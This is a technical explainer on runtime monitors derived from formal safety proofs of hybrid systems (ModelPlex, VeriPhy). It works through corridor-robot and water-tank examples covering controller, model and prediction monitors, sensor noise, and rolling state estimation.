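A faulty model also shows up in the check. Platzer gives one for a bouncing ball, where the "controller" is the bounce itself:

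```
(x = 0 ∧ v⁺ = −v  ∨  x > 0 ∧ v⁺ = v)  ∧  x⁺ = x
```

Here x is the height. On the ground, the velocity must change sign while the speed stays the same. A real ball loses some speed with each bounce, so it fails this check the first time it lands. The proof about the model is correct, but the model assumes a ball that loses no energy.

### What a passed check guarantees

Theorem 2 in Mitsch and Platzer's article has four assumptions. The model has the form (ctrl; plant)∗, where `plant` is a differential equation with constraint H. Its safety proof uses a loop invariant J. In the prior state J is true. The real control software changes only variables that `ctrl` may change. If ⟨ctrl⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ H) is then true for the prior and posterior state, three things follow:

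- `ctrl` has a run from the prior to the posterior state.
- J is true in the posterior state.
- `plant` has at least one run that starts in the posterior state.

For the robot, J is d ≥ 0. A decision does not change the distance, so the second conclusion adds nothing. Safety during the next cycle follows from the first conclusion and the step condition of the safety proof, J → [ctrl; plant]J. If the robot now moves as `plant` describes, the decision and the motion form one cycle of the model, so d is still at least 0 at the end. For example, a robot that chooses 240 mm/s at 56,000 µm has at least 3,200 µm left after 220 ms.

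The theorem does not establish that the real motion follows `plant`, so an approaching obstacle can still cause a collision after an accepted command.

The check also assumes that J is true before the controller runs. At d = −1, for example, it accepts a stop because it allows v⁺ = 0 at any distance. Only the model monitor, which compares successive measurements, can establish that J held when the controller started.

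A run of zero seconds can satisfy the third conclusion, so the check lets the controller open the drain of an empty water tank, although the model has no run of positive length from there. The constraint H still makes the check reject every command in the faulty robot model, where `t ≥ ε` becomes 0 ≥ ε after the clock reset. Mitsch and Platzer's 2014 version of the theorem did not include H. Without it, the check would accept commands in this model, and the fault would appear only in the next comparison with the physics.

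A rejected decision is easy to correct because it has had no effect yet. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to uncertain measurements, states that a fallback can repair a violation provided the program can still discard or undo the actions that caused it.

Mitsch and Platzer demonstrated the difference in a simulation of the water tank, whose controller ran every 2 seconds. After 4 seconds the controller monitor rejected an excessive inflow before the valves could act on it. The model monitor alone would have missed the fault for another cycle. Between 12 and 14 seconds the simulation added an inflow of 1/20 that was missing from the model. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was fine, but the model monitor reported it at 14 seconds.

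The check needs only the values before and after a decision, so the control software can be a black box. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* contrasts this with proving the control software correct, which depends on the programming language and requires interactive proofs about that controller's behavior.

### When the derivation always succeeds

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the derivation is fully automatic for models of the form (ctrl; plant)∗ that contain no further loops and whose differential equations have solutions expressible in arithmetic. The loop invariant and H must also be arithmetic formulas. Under these conditions, an algorithm can decide whether a given arithmetic formula F is a correct controller monitor, meaning that F → ⟨ctrl⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ H) is valid (Theorem 4). The theorem also covers the model monitor and the prediction monitor, provided that for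 the prediction monitor the rates of change differ from the model by at most a constant amount.

No step of the proof requires a guess. Proving a property of a loop requires finding an invariant, but Lemma 5 has removed the only loop. A solvable differential equation can be replaced by its solution. This leaves a question in real arithmetic, for which decision procedures exist.

Theorem 5 states that under the same conditions an algorithm can also compute the check. The shorter of Mitsch and Platzer's two proofs goes through all formulas one by one and tests each with the procedure from Theorem 4. This settles the theoretical question but has little practical value, since the formula "false" also passes the test because it implies everything. A robot with this check would reject every command.

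The second proof shows that Algorithm 1 cannot get stuck before only plain arithmetic is left. If it did, the formula it got stuck on would contain a loop, a differential equation or a quantifier. But the conditions exclude loops, the solution axiom removes differential equations, and quantifier elimination rewrites the formula without its quantifiers.

A controller monitor doesn't need everything the theorems assume, because Lemma 6 removes the differential equation without solving it, as in the ground robot model. The theorems also give no useful bound on running time, because quantifier elimination takes doubly exponential time. The corridor robot example doesn't need quantifier elimination, because v = v⁺ already determines the speed.

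### Branching proofs and rewriting in place

In 2014, Mitsch and Platzer derived the checks in KeYmaera 3, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, with proof rules that work only on the outermost operator of a formula. When that operator is an "and", the proof splits into branches. If an "or" surrounds the "and", its other side ends up in every branch. For the robot's envelope the effect is:

```
(d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0

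   branch 1:   d ≥ εV ∨ v⁺ = 0
   branch 2:   0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V ∨ v⁺ = 0
```

The two branches together are equivalent to the original formula, but v⁺ = 0 now occurs twice. More control choices lead to more repetition. Mitsch and Platzer had to simplify the collected conditions with the computer algebra system Mathematica. Since they had no proof that its output was correct, they checked the simplified conditions again in KeYmaera 3.

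Quantifiers added work to the derivation. A rule that applies only to the outermost operator has to pick a value for v as soon as it reaches ∃v, before it reaches the condition v = v⁺. Mitsch and Platzer could insert a placeholder and restore the quantifier over all affected branches at the end. They could also choose v⁺ in advance, which works if the rest of the program does not change v, but in KeYmaera 3 they had to do this by hand. For the ground robot, the automatic derivation with placeholders took 1,210 steps and left 196 open branches. Choosing the values in advance reduced this to 98 steps and 10 open branches, but 68 of the steps were manual. Rechecking the final formula took 26,166 steps with either method.

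The 2016 method replaces formulas with equivalent ones wherever they occur inside a larger formula. This doesn't change the larger formula's truth, so the proof no longer has to split. The quantifier can also stay where it is until v = v⁺ appears, as in the derivation above. KeYmaera X proves every replacement in a side branch, and all of these close. For the ground robot, the proof had 6,425 steps and 2,730 branches, far more than before, but no step was manual and only one branch stayed open. That branch contains the finished check, which needs no external simplification or recheck.

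### Search, chase and the five case studies

KeYmaera X can order these replacements in two ways. The backward search starts from the diamond formula, finds its topmost program, applies the matching axiom and searches again from the top. The forward chase is recursive and does not need to search, because each step determines where the next axiom applies.

The chase also proves the diamond version of each axiom once and reuses it, while the search proves it again at every occurrence. These proofs are needed because the basic axioms of dL are about the box, for example [α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P. The diamond versions follow from them because ⟨α⟩P means the same as ¬[α]¬P. The chase also leaves assignments until late, which avoids extra steps for auxiliary assignments that change nothing.

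Mitsch and Platzer compared the methods on five models of a water tank, a cruise control system, a system that keeps cars to a speed limit, the European train control system and the ground robot. The size of a check is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in it. The times are averages over 20 runs on a 2.4 GHz processor and are given here only to compare them with each other.

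| Model | Control branches | Steps in safety proof | Check size, 2014 method | Check size, 2016 method | Time, search | Time, chase | Time, recheck of 2014 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 38 | 20 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Cruise control | 3 | 969 | 84 | 78 | 22.9 | 3.3 | over 1,000 |
| Speed limit | 6 | 410 | 2,452 | 163 | 30.4 | 2.1 | 204.9 |
| Train control | 8 | 193 | 153 | – | – | – | – |
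| Ground robot | 3 | 3,350 | 121 | 108 | 72.1 | 23.4 | over 1,000 |

The chase was 3 to 14 times faster than the search. The recheck made the older method slow. The 2014 derivation by itself took about as long as the chase, and it was faster for the speed limit model, at 0.69 against 2.1.

The 2014 sizes were measured after simplification, so they understate the repetition. Before simplification, the conditions for cruise control, train control and the ground robot were about ten times as long. Simplification did not shrink the check for the speed limit model at all, and the 2016 method made the largest difference there, producing 163 operators instead of 2,452.

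The check is derived from the control program alone, so a longer safety proof does not mean a longer check. The proof for the ground robot has about eight times as many steps as the one for the speed limit model, but the robot's check is a third smaller because the speed limit model has twice as many control branches.

The 2016 results for the model monitor cover only the water tank. The new method produced a monitor with 58 operators, compared with 32 after simplification under the old method. KeYmaera X did not yet support differential inequalities or arbitrary differential equations inside a diamond modality. Mitsch and Platzer reused the five safety proofs from KeYmaera 3 instead of redoing them in KeYmaera X, so in these case studies the safety proofs and the new checks come from different provers.

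## Deriving the checks on the physical world

The controller monitor can reject a bad command before it reaches the motors. Because there is, in Platzer's words, "no source code for physics", the robot can check the physical part of the model only afterwards, from measurements.

The model monitor compares the prior and posterior states of a whole control cycle. The prior state holds the values from before the controller ran, and the posterior state holds the new distance d⁺, the speed v⁺ at which the robot drove, and the time t⁺ since the decision. The monitor is a formula over these two states that implies ⟨ctrl; plant⟩Υ⁺.

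### Solving the differential equation

The derivation begins like that of the controller monitor, with state recall and the removal of the loop. It cannot skip the motion with Lemma 6, since the motion is what it has to check. Instead it uses an axiom that replaces a differential equation by its solution:

```
⟨x′ = θ & H⟩P  ↔  ∃T ≥ 0 ( H is true at every time from 0 to T
                            ∧  P is true at time T )
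```

The axiom applies only if the proposed solution really solves the equation, which KeYmaera X proves in a side branch. The robot's clock reads 0 when the motion starts, so after T milliseconds the distance is d − vT and the clock reads T. The motion becomes:

```
∃T ≥ 0 ( T ≤ ε  ∧  d − vT = d⁺  ∧  v = v⁺  ∧  T = t⁺ )
```

Here T ≤ ε stands for the condition that the clock stays below the limit at every moment up to T. The equation T = t⁺ leaves only one candidate for the duration, just as v = v⁺ leaves only one for the speed. Together with the two branches of the control decision, this gives the robot's model monitor:

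```
((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0)  ∧  d⁺ = d − v⁺·t⁺  ∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
```

The first part checks the control envelope and catches a faulty command. The second checks the motion and catches a moving obstacle. The third checks the time limit and catches a clock that has run past it.

Mitsch and Platzer point out two mistakes that are easy to make when writing such a formula by hand. One is to turn the assignment `t := 0` into the condition t⁺ = 0. The clock keeps running during the motion, so this condition would reject every cycle that takes any time. The other mistake concerns the evolution domain constraint, which must hold from the beginning of the motion to its end. For the water tank, the check must therefore require a non-negative water level in both states. The axiom covers both points, so deriving the formula by proof avoids these mistakes.

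Model monitors can be much larger than controller monitors. With their 2014 method, Mitsch and Platzer obtained these sizes, counted in operators:

| Model | Controller monitor | Model monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 32 |
| Cruise control | 84 | 1,111 |
| Speed limit | 2,452 | 19,850 |

The model monitors for cruise control and the speed limit were already too large for Mathematica to simplify.

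### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 in Mitsch and Platzer's article applies to a model with a safety proof and a sequence of measured states. It assumes that the first state satisfies the model's initial assumptions and that variables the model does not change keep their values. If every pair of consecutive states also satisfies ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩Υ⁺, or a stronger formula such as the robot's model monitor, then the last state satisfies the safety condition.

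The proof is by induction. The model can reach the first state from itself by repeating the loop zero times. Each pair of consecutive states that passes the check extends this run, so if every pair passes, the model can reach every later state from the first. The safety proof covers every state the model can reach, including these.

By the same argument the loop invariant J holds in every measured state, which is what the controller monitor's theorem assumes before each decision.

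The guarantee holds only if every check since the start has passed, so later successes do not restore it after a failure. For example, a robot standing at d = −1 passes the model monitor in every cycle, because v⁺ = 0 and the distance does not change. But no sequence of passed checks leads to this state from one with d ≥ 0.

### One millimeter of error

Suppose the robot is at d = 500,000 µm, drives at 250 mm/s and takes its next measurement after 200 ms. The model monitor requires d⁺ = 450,000 µm exactly. If the sensor is off by one millimeter and reports 451,000, the check fails, although the robot is 45 cm from the obstacle and moved as the model predicts. A clock error of 1 ms would also make the check fail, since it changes the expected distance by 250 µm.

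The robot's real sensor can be off by 3 cm in either direction. Two readings with opposite errors can make the distance covered look 6 cm too long or too short, which is more than the 5.5 cm the robot can travel in a cycle. Mitsch and Platzer describe checks derived from exact models as safe but too conservative, because they would switch to the fallback rather often.

Replacing the equation with a tolerance of a few centimeters requires a separate proof, because the new check would be weaker than ⟨ctrl; plant⟩Υ⁺. It would accept motions that the model excludes, so Theorem 1 would no longer apply.

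### Putting the disturbance into the model

One solution is to include the expected deviations in the model, prove the new model safe and derive the check from it. Mitsch and Platzer do this for the water tank with differential inequalities, which bound a rate of change instead of fixing it:

```
{ x′ ≤ f·b,  t′ ≥ 1 − c  &  x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
```

Here x is the water level and f is the commanded flow. The real inflow may exceed the commanded flow by a factor of b, and the clock may run slow by up to c. The tank may lose water at any rate, for instance through a leak, and the clock may run arbitrarily fast, since neither can make the tank overflow. The measured level may differ from the real level by up to u.

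These allowances make the control envelope smaller. For a measured level xₛ, the largest permitted inflow is (m − xₛ − u)(1 − c)/(bε) instead of (m − x)/ε. In a tank with m = 1, a measured level of 0.5 and a cycle of 2 seconds, the exact model permits an inflow of up to 0.25. With u = 0.05, c = 0.1 and b = 1.1, the limit drops to about 0.18.

For the corridor robot, suppose that the motors deliver the commanded speed to within 4%:

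```
{ −1.04·v ≤ d′ ≤ −0.96·v,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε }
```

The safety proof now needs the stricter test d ≥ 1.04·εV, which raises the threshold from 55,000 to 57,200 µm.

To derive the check, the proof rewrites the inequality as the equation d′ = −w·v with an unknown factor w between 0.96 and 1.04. This factor may change at any moment, so the equation has no single solution. Lemma 7 replaces the fluctuating factor by a constant mean:

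```
∃w̄ ⟨d′ = −w̄·v & H⟩P   →   ⟨d′ = −w·v for some changing w & H⟩P
```

If the model can reach a state with a constant disturbance, it can also reach it with a fluctuating one, since a constant is a special case. The implication runs from the stronger formula to the weaker one, as the derivation of a check requires. With a constant factor the equation has the solution d − w̄·v·t. Quantifier elimination then removes w̄, and the equation in the robot's model monitor becomes:

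```
0.96·v⁺·t⁺  ≤  d − d⁺  ≤  1.04·v⁺·t⁺
```

In the example, the check now accepts any distance from 448,000 to 452,000 µm. Replacing the factor w by its mean doesn't change which final distances are possible here, because however w varies during a cycle, its average lies between 0.96 and 1.04 and leads to the same final distance.

The reading of 451,000 passes, but a reading with a 3 cm sensor error still fails. Sensor errors do not change the motion, so the model needs a separate term for them, like u in the water tank model.

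The choice of disturbance also affects whether a safety proof exists. If the real speed could differ from the commanded one by 10 mm/s at any speed, including zero, a robot commanded to stop could creep toward the wall and eventually reach it from any distance. No controller that can only drive forward or stop could prevent this. With a disturbance proportional to the speed, a stopped robot stays where it is.

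### A looser check taken from the safety proof

Bohrer and colleagues keep the exact model and loosen the check instead. Their starting point is that a safety proof rarely needs the exact path. The robot's proof uses only two facts about the motion, that t ≤ ε and that d ≥ v(ε − t) throughout the cycle. VeriPhy's plant monitor tests these two facts on the measured values:

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε   ∧   d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺)
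```

Here v is the speed that the sandbox has already sent to the motors. The check tests whether the robot has enough room left to continue at speed v until the end of the longest permitted cycle. It does not use the prior distance d.

By Lemma 2 in Bohrer and colleagues' paper, the loop invariant holds if the controller monitor has accepted the decision and the plant monitor accepts the measurement. For the robot, ε − t⁺ is not negative because of the time limit, and v is not negative because of the controller monitor. Their product is therefore at least 0, and so is d⁺. Both conditions are necessary. Without the time limit, for example, the right-hand side after a 300 ms cycle would be 250 · (−80) = −20,000, and the check would accept a robot 2 cm inside the wall.

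The table compares the three checks for the cycle that starts at d = 500,000 µm and lasts 200 ms at 250 mm/s. The plant monitor's threshold is 250 · 20 = 5,000 µm.

| Measured d⁺ (µm) | Possible cause | Exact model monitor | Model monitor with 4% disturbance | Plant monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | Motion as modeled | accept | accept | accept |
| 451,000 | Sensor off by 1 mm | reject | accept | accept |
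| 420,000 | Sensor off by 3 cm | reject | reject | accept |
| 250,000 | Obstacle 20 cm closer | reject | reject | accept |
| 700,000 | Obstacle 25 cm farther away | reject | reject | accept |
| 4,000 | Obstacle almost 45 cm closer | reject | reject | reject |

An invariant does not always lead to a looser check. Platzer derives a plant monitor for a ball in free flight from the invariant 2gx = 2gH − v², where x is the height, H the initial height and g the gravitational acceleration:

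```
2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²   ∧   v⁺ ≤ v   ∧   x ≥ 0   ∧   x⁺ ≥ 0
```

The first condition expresses conservation of energy. A ball moving backward in time would also satisfy it, so the check also requires v⁺ ≤ v, because gravity can only reduce the upward velocity. The formula doesn't mention time, so nobody has to measure how long the ball was in the air. But the energy condition is an equation, so any measurement error violates it. The robot's plant monitor tolerates errors because its invariant is an inequality with a large margin in most situations.

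### What an alarm means

The plant monitor accepts an obstacle that has jumped 20 cm, although the model does not include such motion. The jump does not affect safety at that moment, because a robot 25 cm from an obstacle can choose its next action as if the obstacle had always been there. The loop invariant holds, which is all the safety proof needs to continue.

An alarm from the plant monitor therefore means that the condition needed for the next step of the proof no longer holds for the robot. Bohrer and colleagues write that the sandbox's immediate response to a failed check ensures "early detection of any model deviations". This is too strong for the robot, because the differential equation can describe the corridor incorrectly without triggering an alarm. They also argue that the absence of excessive alarms helps to validate the model. With the plant monitor, alarm-free drives are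 evidence that d ≥ v(ε − t) holds in practice, but much weaker evidence that d′ = −v does.

This matters when a deviation persists. Suppose an obstacle approaches at 100 mm/s while the robot drives toward it at 250 mm/s, with cycles of 220 ms. The distance shrinks by 77,000 µm per cycle:

| Cycle | d before (µm) | d after (µm) | Exact model monitor | Controller monitor | Plant monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
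| 1 | 300,000 | 223,000 | reject | accept | accept |
| 2 | 223,000 | 146,000 | reject | accept | accept |
| 3 | 146,000 | 69,000 | reject | accept | accept |
| 4 | 69,000 | −8,000 | reject | accept | reject |

The exact check detects the moving obstacle after the first cycle, when the robot still has 22 cm to stop. The plant monitor first fails after the collision. At 69,000 µm, every condition the plant monitor tests is true, and the controller monitor also accepts full speed because the distance is above its 55,000 µm threshold.

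Engineers who need an early warning could run a tolerant model monitor alongside the plant monitor and let its alarm slow the robot down. The tolerance would have to cover the sensor's error. With errors of several centimeters per reading, a single comparison would often miss an obstacle that moves 2.2 cm per cycle.

### The time between two measurements

All of these checks use only the robot's state at the moments when it takes a measurement. Suppose it measures 300,000 µm and then, after driving at full speed for 220 ms, 245,000 µm. The exact model monitor accepts this because the model has a run that connects the two states, but the real system may not have followed that run. For example, someone could have pushed a box against the robot and pulled it back between the measurements.

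Without further assumptions, no check on the measured values can exclude this. Mitsch and Platzer relate the problem to a known result about computing the reachable states of a hybrid system. Evaluating the system at individual points is not enough, and an approximation with a guaranteed error requires a known bound on the rates of change.

In the example, the distance would have to change by 545,000 µm in 220 ms to shrink from 300,000 µm to zero and grow back to 245,000 µm, an average speed of about 2.5 m/s. A person's hand can move that fast. But if the distance never changes faster than 260 mm/s, it can change by at most 57,200 µm between the measurements, and the robot never comes closer than about 244,000 µm.

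VeriPhy's theorem has the same limit. VeriPhy's sandbox program replaces the motion with a new measurement and a test, so the theorem covers only the state after each completed cycle. Safety at the moments in between depends on the assumption that the real motion is close enough to the model.

A check that runs after a deviation has occurred can also be too late to keep the system safe. In the water tank simulation, the extra inflow had raised the level by a tenth of the tank's maximum before the model monitor detected it. Mitsch and Platzer note that the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. To guarantee safety in advance, the system has to check each decision against the worst deviation that could occur before the next decision.

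### Looking one cycle ahead

The prediction monitor does this. It runs at the same moment as the controller monitor. Its derivation uses a second version of the plant, in which each rate of change may deviate from the model by up to δ. For the robot, with an exact clock, this version is:

```
plantδ  ≡  t := 0;  { −v − δ ≤ d′ ≤ −v + δ,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε }
```

The condition to check combines both operators of dL:

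```
⟨ctrl⟩ ( Υ⁺  ∧  t ≤ ε  ∧  [plantδ] J )
```

The diamond means that the verified controller could have made this decision, and the box means that J holds throughout every motion that may follow. Theorem 3 assumes that the exact model has a safety proof with the invariant J and that J holds before the decision. Under these assumptions, if the condition above is true, J holds in every state that `ctrl` followed by `plantδ` can reach. These include the states at all moments between two measurements, because a differential equation may stop at any time.

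For the robot, J is d ≥ 0. The distance shrinks fastest at v + δ, for at most ε, so the box formula becomes simple arithmetic:

```
[plantδ] d ≥ 0   ↔   d ≥ (v + δ)·ε
```

The proof is like the one for the exact model, with d ≥ (v + δ)(ε − t) as the condition that holds throughout the motion. The diamond of `ctrl` turns v into v⁺, as before. The prediction monitor is therefore the controller monitor with the additional condition d ≥ (v⁺ + δ)·ε. With a deviation of 10 mm/s, the required distances are:

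| Proposed v⁺ (mm/s) | Controller monitor: d at least (µm) | Additional condition: d at least (µm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no condition | 2,200 |
| 100 | 55,000 | 24,200 |
| 240 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| 250 | 55,000 | 57,200 |

At speeds up to 240 mm/s, the additional condition does not restrict driving, because the corridor envelope already reserves enough room for the top speed. At full speed, the condition adds 2.2 mm.

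The first row is more serious. Below 2,200 µm the prediction monitor rejects even a stop, because a robot that drifts at 10 mm/s could touch the obstacle within one cycle. The fallback is itself a stop, so the theorem covers no action at this distance. The robot can still stop, but nobody has proved that stopping will prevent a collision.

Mitsch and Platzer keep this disturbance out of the main model. If the repeated loop included a drift of 10 mm/s, the safety claim would be false, because the drift could continue forever. The prediction monitor instead accounts for the drift one cycle at a time, starting from the distance the robot has just measured.

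They also considered a simpler check, [plantδ]J, which omits the controller. It would be safe too, but it would not use the controller's actual decision. For the robot, this would mean assuming top speed in every cycle and requiring 57,200 µm even for slow driving.

The guarantee fails if δ is too small. When the obstacle approaches at 100 mm/s, a prediction monitor with δ = 10 mm/s accepts full speed at 69,000 µm, and the robot collides as before. With δ = 100 mm/s, full speed requires 77,000 µm, so the robot stops at 69,000 µm. But three cycles later the obstacle is 3,000 µm away, less than the 22,000 µm now required even for stopping. A robot that can only drive forward or stand still cannot avoid an obstacle that keeps approaching, whatever the value of δ.

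A prediction monitor does not require a solution of the differential equation. The box formula only needs a condition that every motion preserves, and dL has proof rules for finding such conditions. Mitsch and Platzer left deriving model monitors without a solution to future work. Their evaluation contains only one prediction monitor, for the water tank. It has 43 operators, compared with 32 for the model monitor, and 31 of the 135 steps in its derivation were manual.

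## Checking with noisy sensors and unmeasured quantities

The checks derived so far compare true distances. Theorem 1 in the 2016 article by Mitsch and Platzer requires a value for every variable that the model changes, but the corridor robot has only a reading d̂, which can differ from its true distance d by up to 3 cm. For some quantities, a machine has no sensor at all.

In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) therefore use a weaker check, which passes if the model allows a transition between some pair of true states that could have produced the two readings. Evaluating this existential quantifier on the robot would be slow, so a proof eliminates it beforehand.

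### The condition for two readings

The model first has to describe how a reading comes about. Let Δ be the largest possible sensor error, which is 30,000 µm for the robot. Each cycle now ends with a measurement:

```
ctrl     ≡  ( (?d̂ ≥ εV + Δ;  v := ∗;  ?0 ≤ v ≤ V)  ∪  v := 0 );  t := 0
plant    ≡  { d′ = −v,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε }
measure  ≡  d̂ := ∗;  ?(d − Δ ≤ d̂ ≤ d + Δ)
```

The controller can use only d̂. Since the true distance may be 3 cm shorter than the reading, the controller may drive only when the reading is at least 85,000 µm, compared with 55,000 µm before. Modelers often put the measurement at the start of the cycle instead, which keeps the loop invariant simpler. Lemma 5 in the 2018 paper shows that the two orders are interchangeable in the safety proof if the invariant does not mention the reading.

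The condition to check at runtime, numbered (9) in the paper, has two quantifiers:

```
∃d ( d̂ − Δ ≤ d ≤ d̂ + Δ   ∧   ⟨ctrl; plant; measure⟩ ∃d⁺ Υ⁺ )
```

The outer quantifier picks a possible true distance before the cycle. The inner one removes the need to know the true distance afterward. The axioms from the earlier derivations turn the programs into arithmetic. The envelope and the time limit do not mention d, so they can move out of the quantifier, which leaves:

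```
∃d ( d̂ − Δ ≤ d ≤ d̂ + Δ   ∧   d − v⁺t⁺ − Δ ≤ d̂⁺ ≤ d − v⁺t⁺ + Δ )
```

The number d has to lie within Δ of d̂ and also within Δ of d̂⁺ + v⁺t⁺. Such a number exists exactly when these two values are at most 2Δ apart. The robot's check is therefore:

```
((d̂ ≥ εV + Δ ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0)   ∧   0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
      ∧   −2Δ  ≤  d̂⁺ − (d̂ − v⁺t⁺)  ≤  2Δ
```

Suppose the robot reads 300,000 µm and then drives at 250 mm/s for 220 ms. The model predicts 245,000, and the check accepts any second reading from 185,000 to 305,000:

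| Second reading (µm) | Possible cause | Exact model monitor | Check with Δ = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245,000 | Motion as modeled | accept | accept |
| 185,000 | Two opposite sensor errors of 3 cm | reject | accept |
| 223,000 | Obstacle approaches at 100 mm/s | reject | accept |
| 300,000 | Motors jammed | reject | accept |
| 180,000 | Obstacle at least 5 mm closer | reject | reject |
| 310,000 | Obstacle at least 5 mm farther away | reject | reject |

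The 6 cm tolerance removes the false alarms but also most of the check's ability to detect faults. With accurate readings, even a robot that keeps driving at full speed after a stop command would pass, because it moves less than 6 cm in one cycle. If the sensor's errors were independent and uniformly distributed, a single comparison would detect the obstacle approaching at 100 mm/s about 7% of the time. Only a jump of more than 4Δ (12 cm) is certain to cause an alarm, because the errors in two readings can hide 6 cm and the tolerance allows another 6 cm.

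### Some true state online, all true states offline

A passed check shows that the readings have a possible explanation, but that explanation may be wrong. For example, a stopped robot measures its distance to the wall as 60,000 µm and then 10,000 µm. Both readings are possible if the robot stayed 35,000 µm from the wall. But an obstacle may have moved instead, and the true distance after the second reading could be as low as −20,000 µm.

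The safety proof has to cover this difference. Mitsch and Platzer require that the loop invariant J hold for every true value within Δ of the reading, and call this stronger condition a contraction. For the robot it is d̂ ≥ Δ. Theorem 4 then states that J holds for the true state after a cycle under four assumptions:

- The contraction holds before the cycle.
- The proof shows that every cycle of the model preserves it.
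- The sensor never errs by more than Δ.
- The readings pass the check.

The corridor robot does not satisfy the second assumption. If it stands still at a true distance of 30,000 µm, its readings can range from 0 to 60,000 µm. A reading of 60,000 µm satisfies the contraction, but if the next reading is 0, that reading violates it, although nothing has moved. Mitsch and Platzer leave it to other research to design controllers that meet the requirement.

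### Readings that no single path explains

Comparing only consecutive readings can also miss an inconsistency across several readings. Suppose the robot stands still and reads 300,000, then 250,000, then 200,000 µm. Each consecutive pair differs by less than 60,000 µm, so the check passes twice. A true distance of 275,000 µm would explain the first pair and 225,000 µm the second, but no single distance is within 30,000 µm of both the first and last readings.

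This happens because each comparison starts from the latest reading, so the true state that ends one explanation may differ by up to 2Δ from the one that starts the next. These differences can add up. By Corollary 1, after n accepted cycles the true value is at most 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's value. For the robot, this is 12 cm after one cycle and 36 cm after five, which take about a second. (Proposition 2 gives a bound of 2Δ for a single cycle. That fits the difference between readings, but each reading can itself be off by Δ.) A safety margin that covered the whole bound would soon stop the robot from moving.

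The remedy is to keep a history, but only in the form of two numbers. The program stores an interval that must contain the true distance. In each cycle it shifts the interval by the distance the robot should have traveled, and then keeps only the part that also lies within Δ of the new reading. If nothing is left, no single path explains all the readings so far. For the obstacle that approaches at 100 mm/s, with accurate readings and a robot at full speed, the intervals are:

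| Cycle | Reading (µm) | Shifted interval | Within Δ of the reading | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 300,000 | – | 270,000 to 330,000 | 270,000 to 330,000 |
| 1 | 223,000 | 215,000 to 275,000 | 193,000 to 253,000 | 215,000 to 253,000 |
| 2 | 146,000 | 160,000 to 198,000 | 116,000 to 176,000 | 160,000 to 176,000 |
| 3 | 69,000 | 105,000 to 121,000 | 39,000 to 99,000 | none, so alarm |

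The pairwise check accepts all three cycles. The interval method raises its alarm at a distance where the controller has to stop anyway, but if the robot had started at 500,000 µm, the alarm would have come at 269,000 µm. The interval method can miss a total deviation of up to 4Δ, or 12 cm, over any number of cycles. The deviation that the pairwise check can miss grows with every cycle.

Mitsch and Platzer call this a rolling state estimator. They store the interval as two offsets l and u from the latest reading and build the update into the model's cycle, which gives condition (10). Theorem 5 transfers the guarantee of Theorem 4 to this estimator, with a contraction over the current interval instead of the full ±Δ. The estimator must never widen the interval. It also solves the problem of the robot standing still, because the lower end of the interval cannot fall while the robot is stopped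 and so stays at least 0 if it was at least 0 before the stop.

The method depends more on the sensor's specification than the pairwise check does. If the true distance is 300,000 µm and the first reading is 345,000 µm, the error is 15,000 µm over the limit, and the interval starts at 315,000 µm, which excludes the true distance. Later accurate readings neither correct this nor trigger an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer assume that sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, removes such outliers, but the corridor robot has only one distance sensor.

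Their own example is a pair of aircraft at constant speed. The controlled aircraft may fly straight or enter a circle, depending on the position of an intruder that flies straight. It measures the intruder's speed, which is 0.5, with an error of up to 0.1. In their illustration the true speed starts to drift at time 6. The pairwise check accepts this at times 6 and 7 and reports a violation only at time 8, when a reading differs from the previous one by more than 0.2. The estimator detects the drift from the history. Since the model assumes a constant speed, its update needs no shift:

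```
l = max(−Δ, v̂₀ − v̂ + l₀)        u = min(Δ, v̂₀ − v̂ + u₀)
```

Here v̂₀, l₀ and u₀ are the previous reading and offsets, and v̂ is the new reading.

### Motors that do not follow commands exactly

The same idea covers a control command whose physical effect cannot be measured, for instance because the wheels slip. In the model, the controller chooses u, and the actual value ũ can be anything within Δ of u but stays constant until the next decision. The check, condition (8), is ⟨α⟩∃ũ⁺Υ⁺, where α is one cycle. It passes if some value of ũ is consistent with everything else the program observed. By Theorem 3, passing the check preserves the loop invariant, provided that the invariant does not mention ũ. No contraction is needed because the remaining quantities are exact.

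In the flight example, the actual turn rate lies between zero and Δ times the rate the pilot commands, so straight flight has no disturbance. For the robot, a motor error of 4% adds at most 2,200 µm per cycle to the tolerance, compared with 60,000 µm from the distance sensor. But the motor error also makes the rolling estimator's shift uncertain, so the interval can widen from one cycle to the next, which Theorem 5 does not allow.

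### Removing the quantifiers in practice

For larger models, eliminating the quantifiers takes the most computation. Mitsch and Platzer first use proof steps to split the formula. A quantifier over an "or" becomes an "or" of two smaller quantified formulas, which helps because each control branch produces one alternative. Parts that do not contain the hidden variable move outside the quantifier, as the envelope did above. Controllers only use readings, so most of the formula can usually be moved this way.

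The 2016 method could check motion only when the differential equation had a polynomial solution. The new method removes this limit by letting the plant jump to any state that satisfies the constraint and the conditions that the safety proof established for the motion. For the aircraft, one expression in position and heading stays constant in straight flight and another stays constant in a circle. The derived check compares their values before and after the cycle, and is similar to VeriPhy's plant monitor.

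The sizes below count operators in the finished check. The middle column gives the size before the quantifiers are removed.

| Model | Exact sensors | Sensor error, with quantifiers | Sensor error, final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 19 | 35 | 100 |
| Flight | 46 | 102 | 169 |
| Train control | 74 | 137 | 206 |

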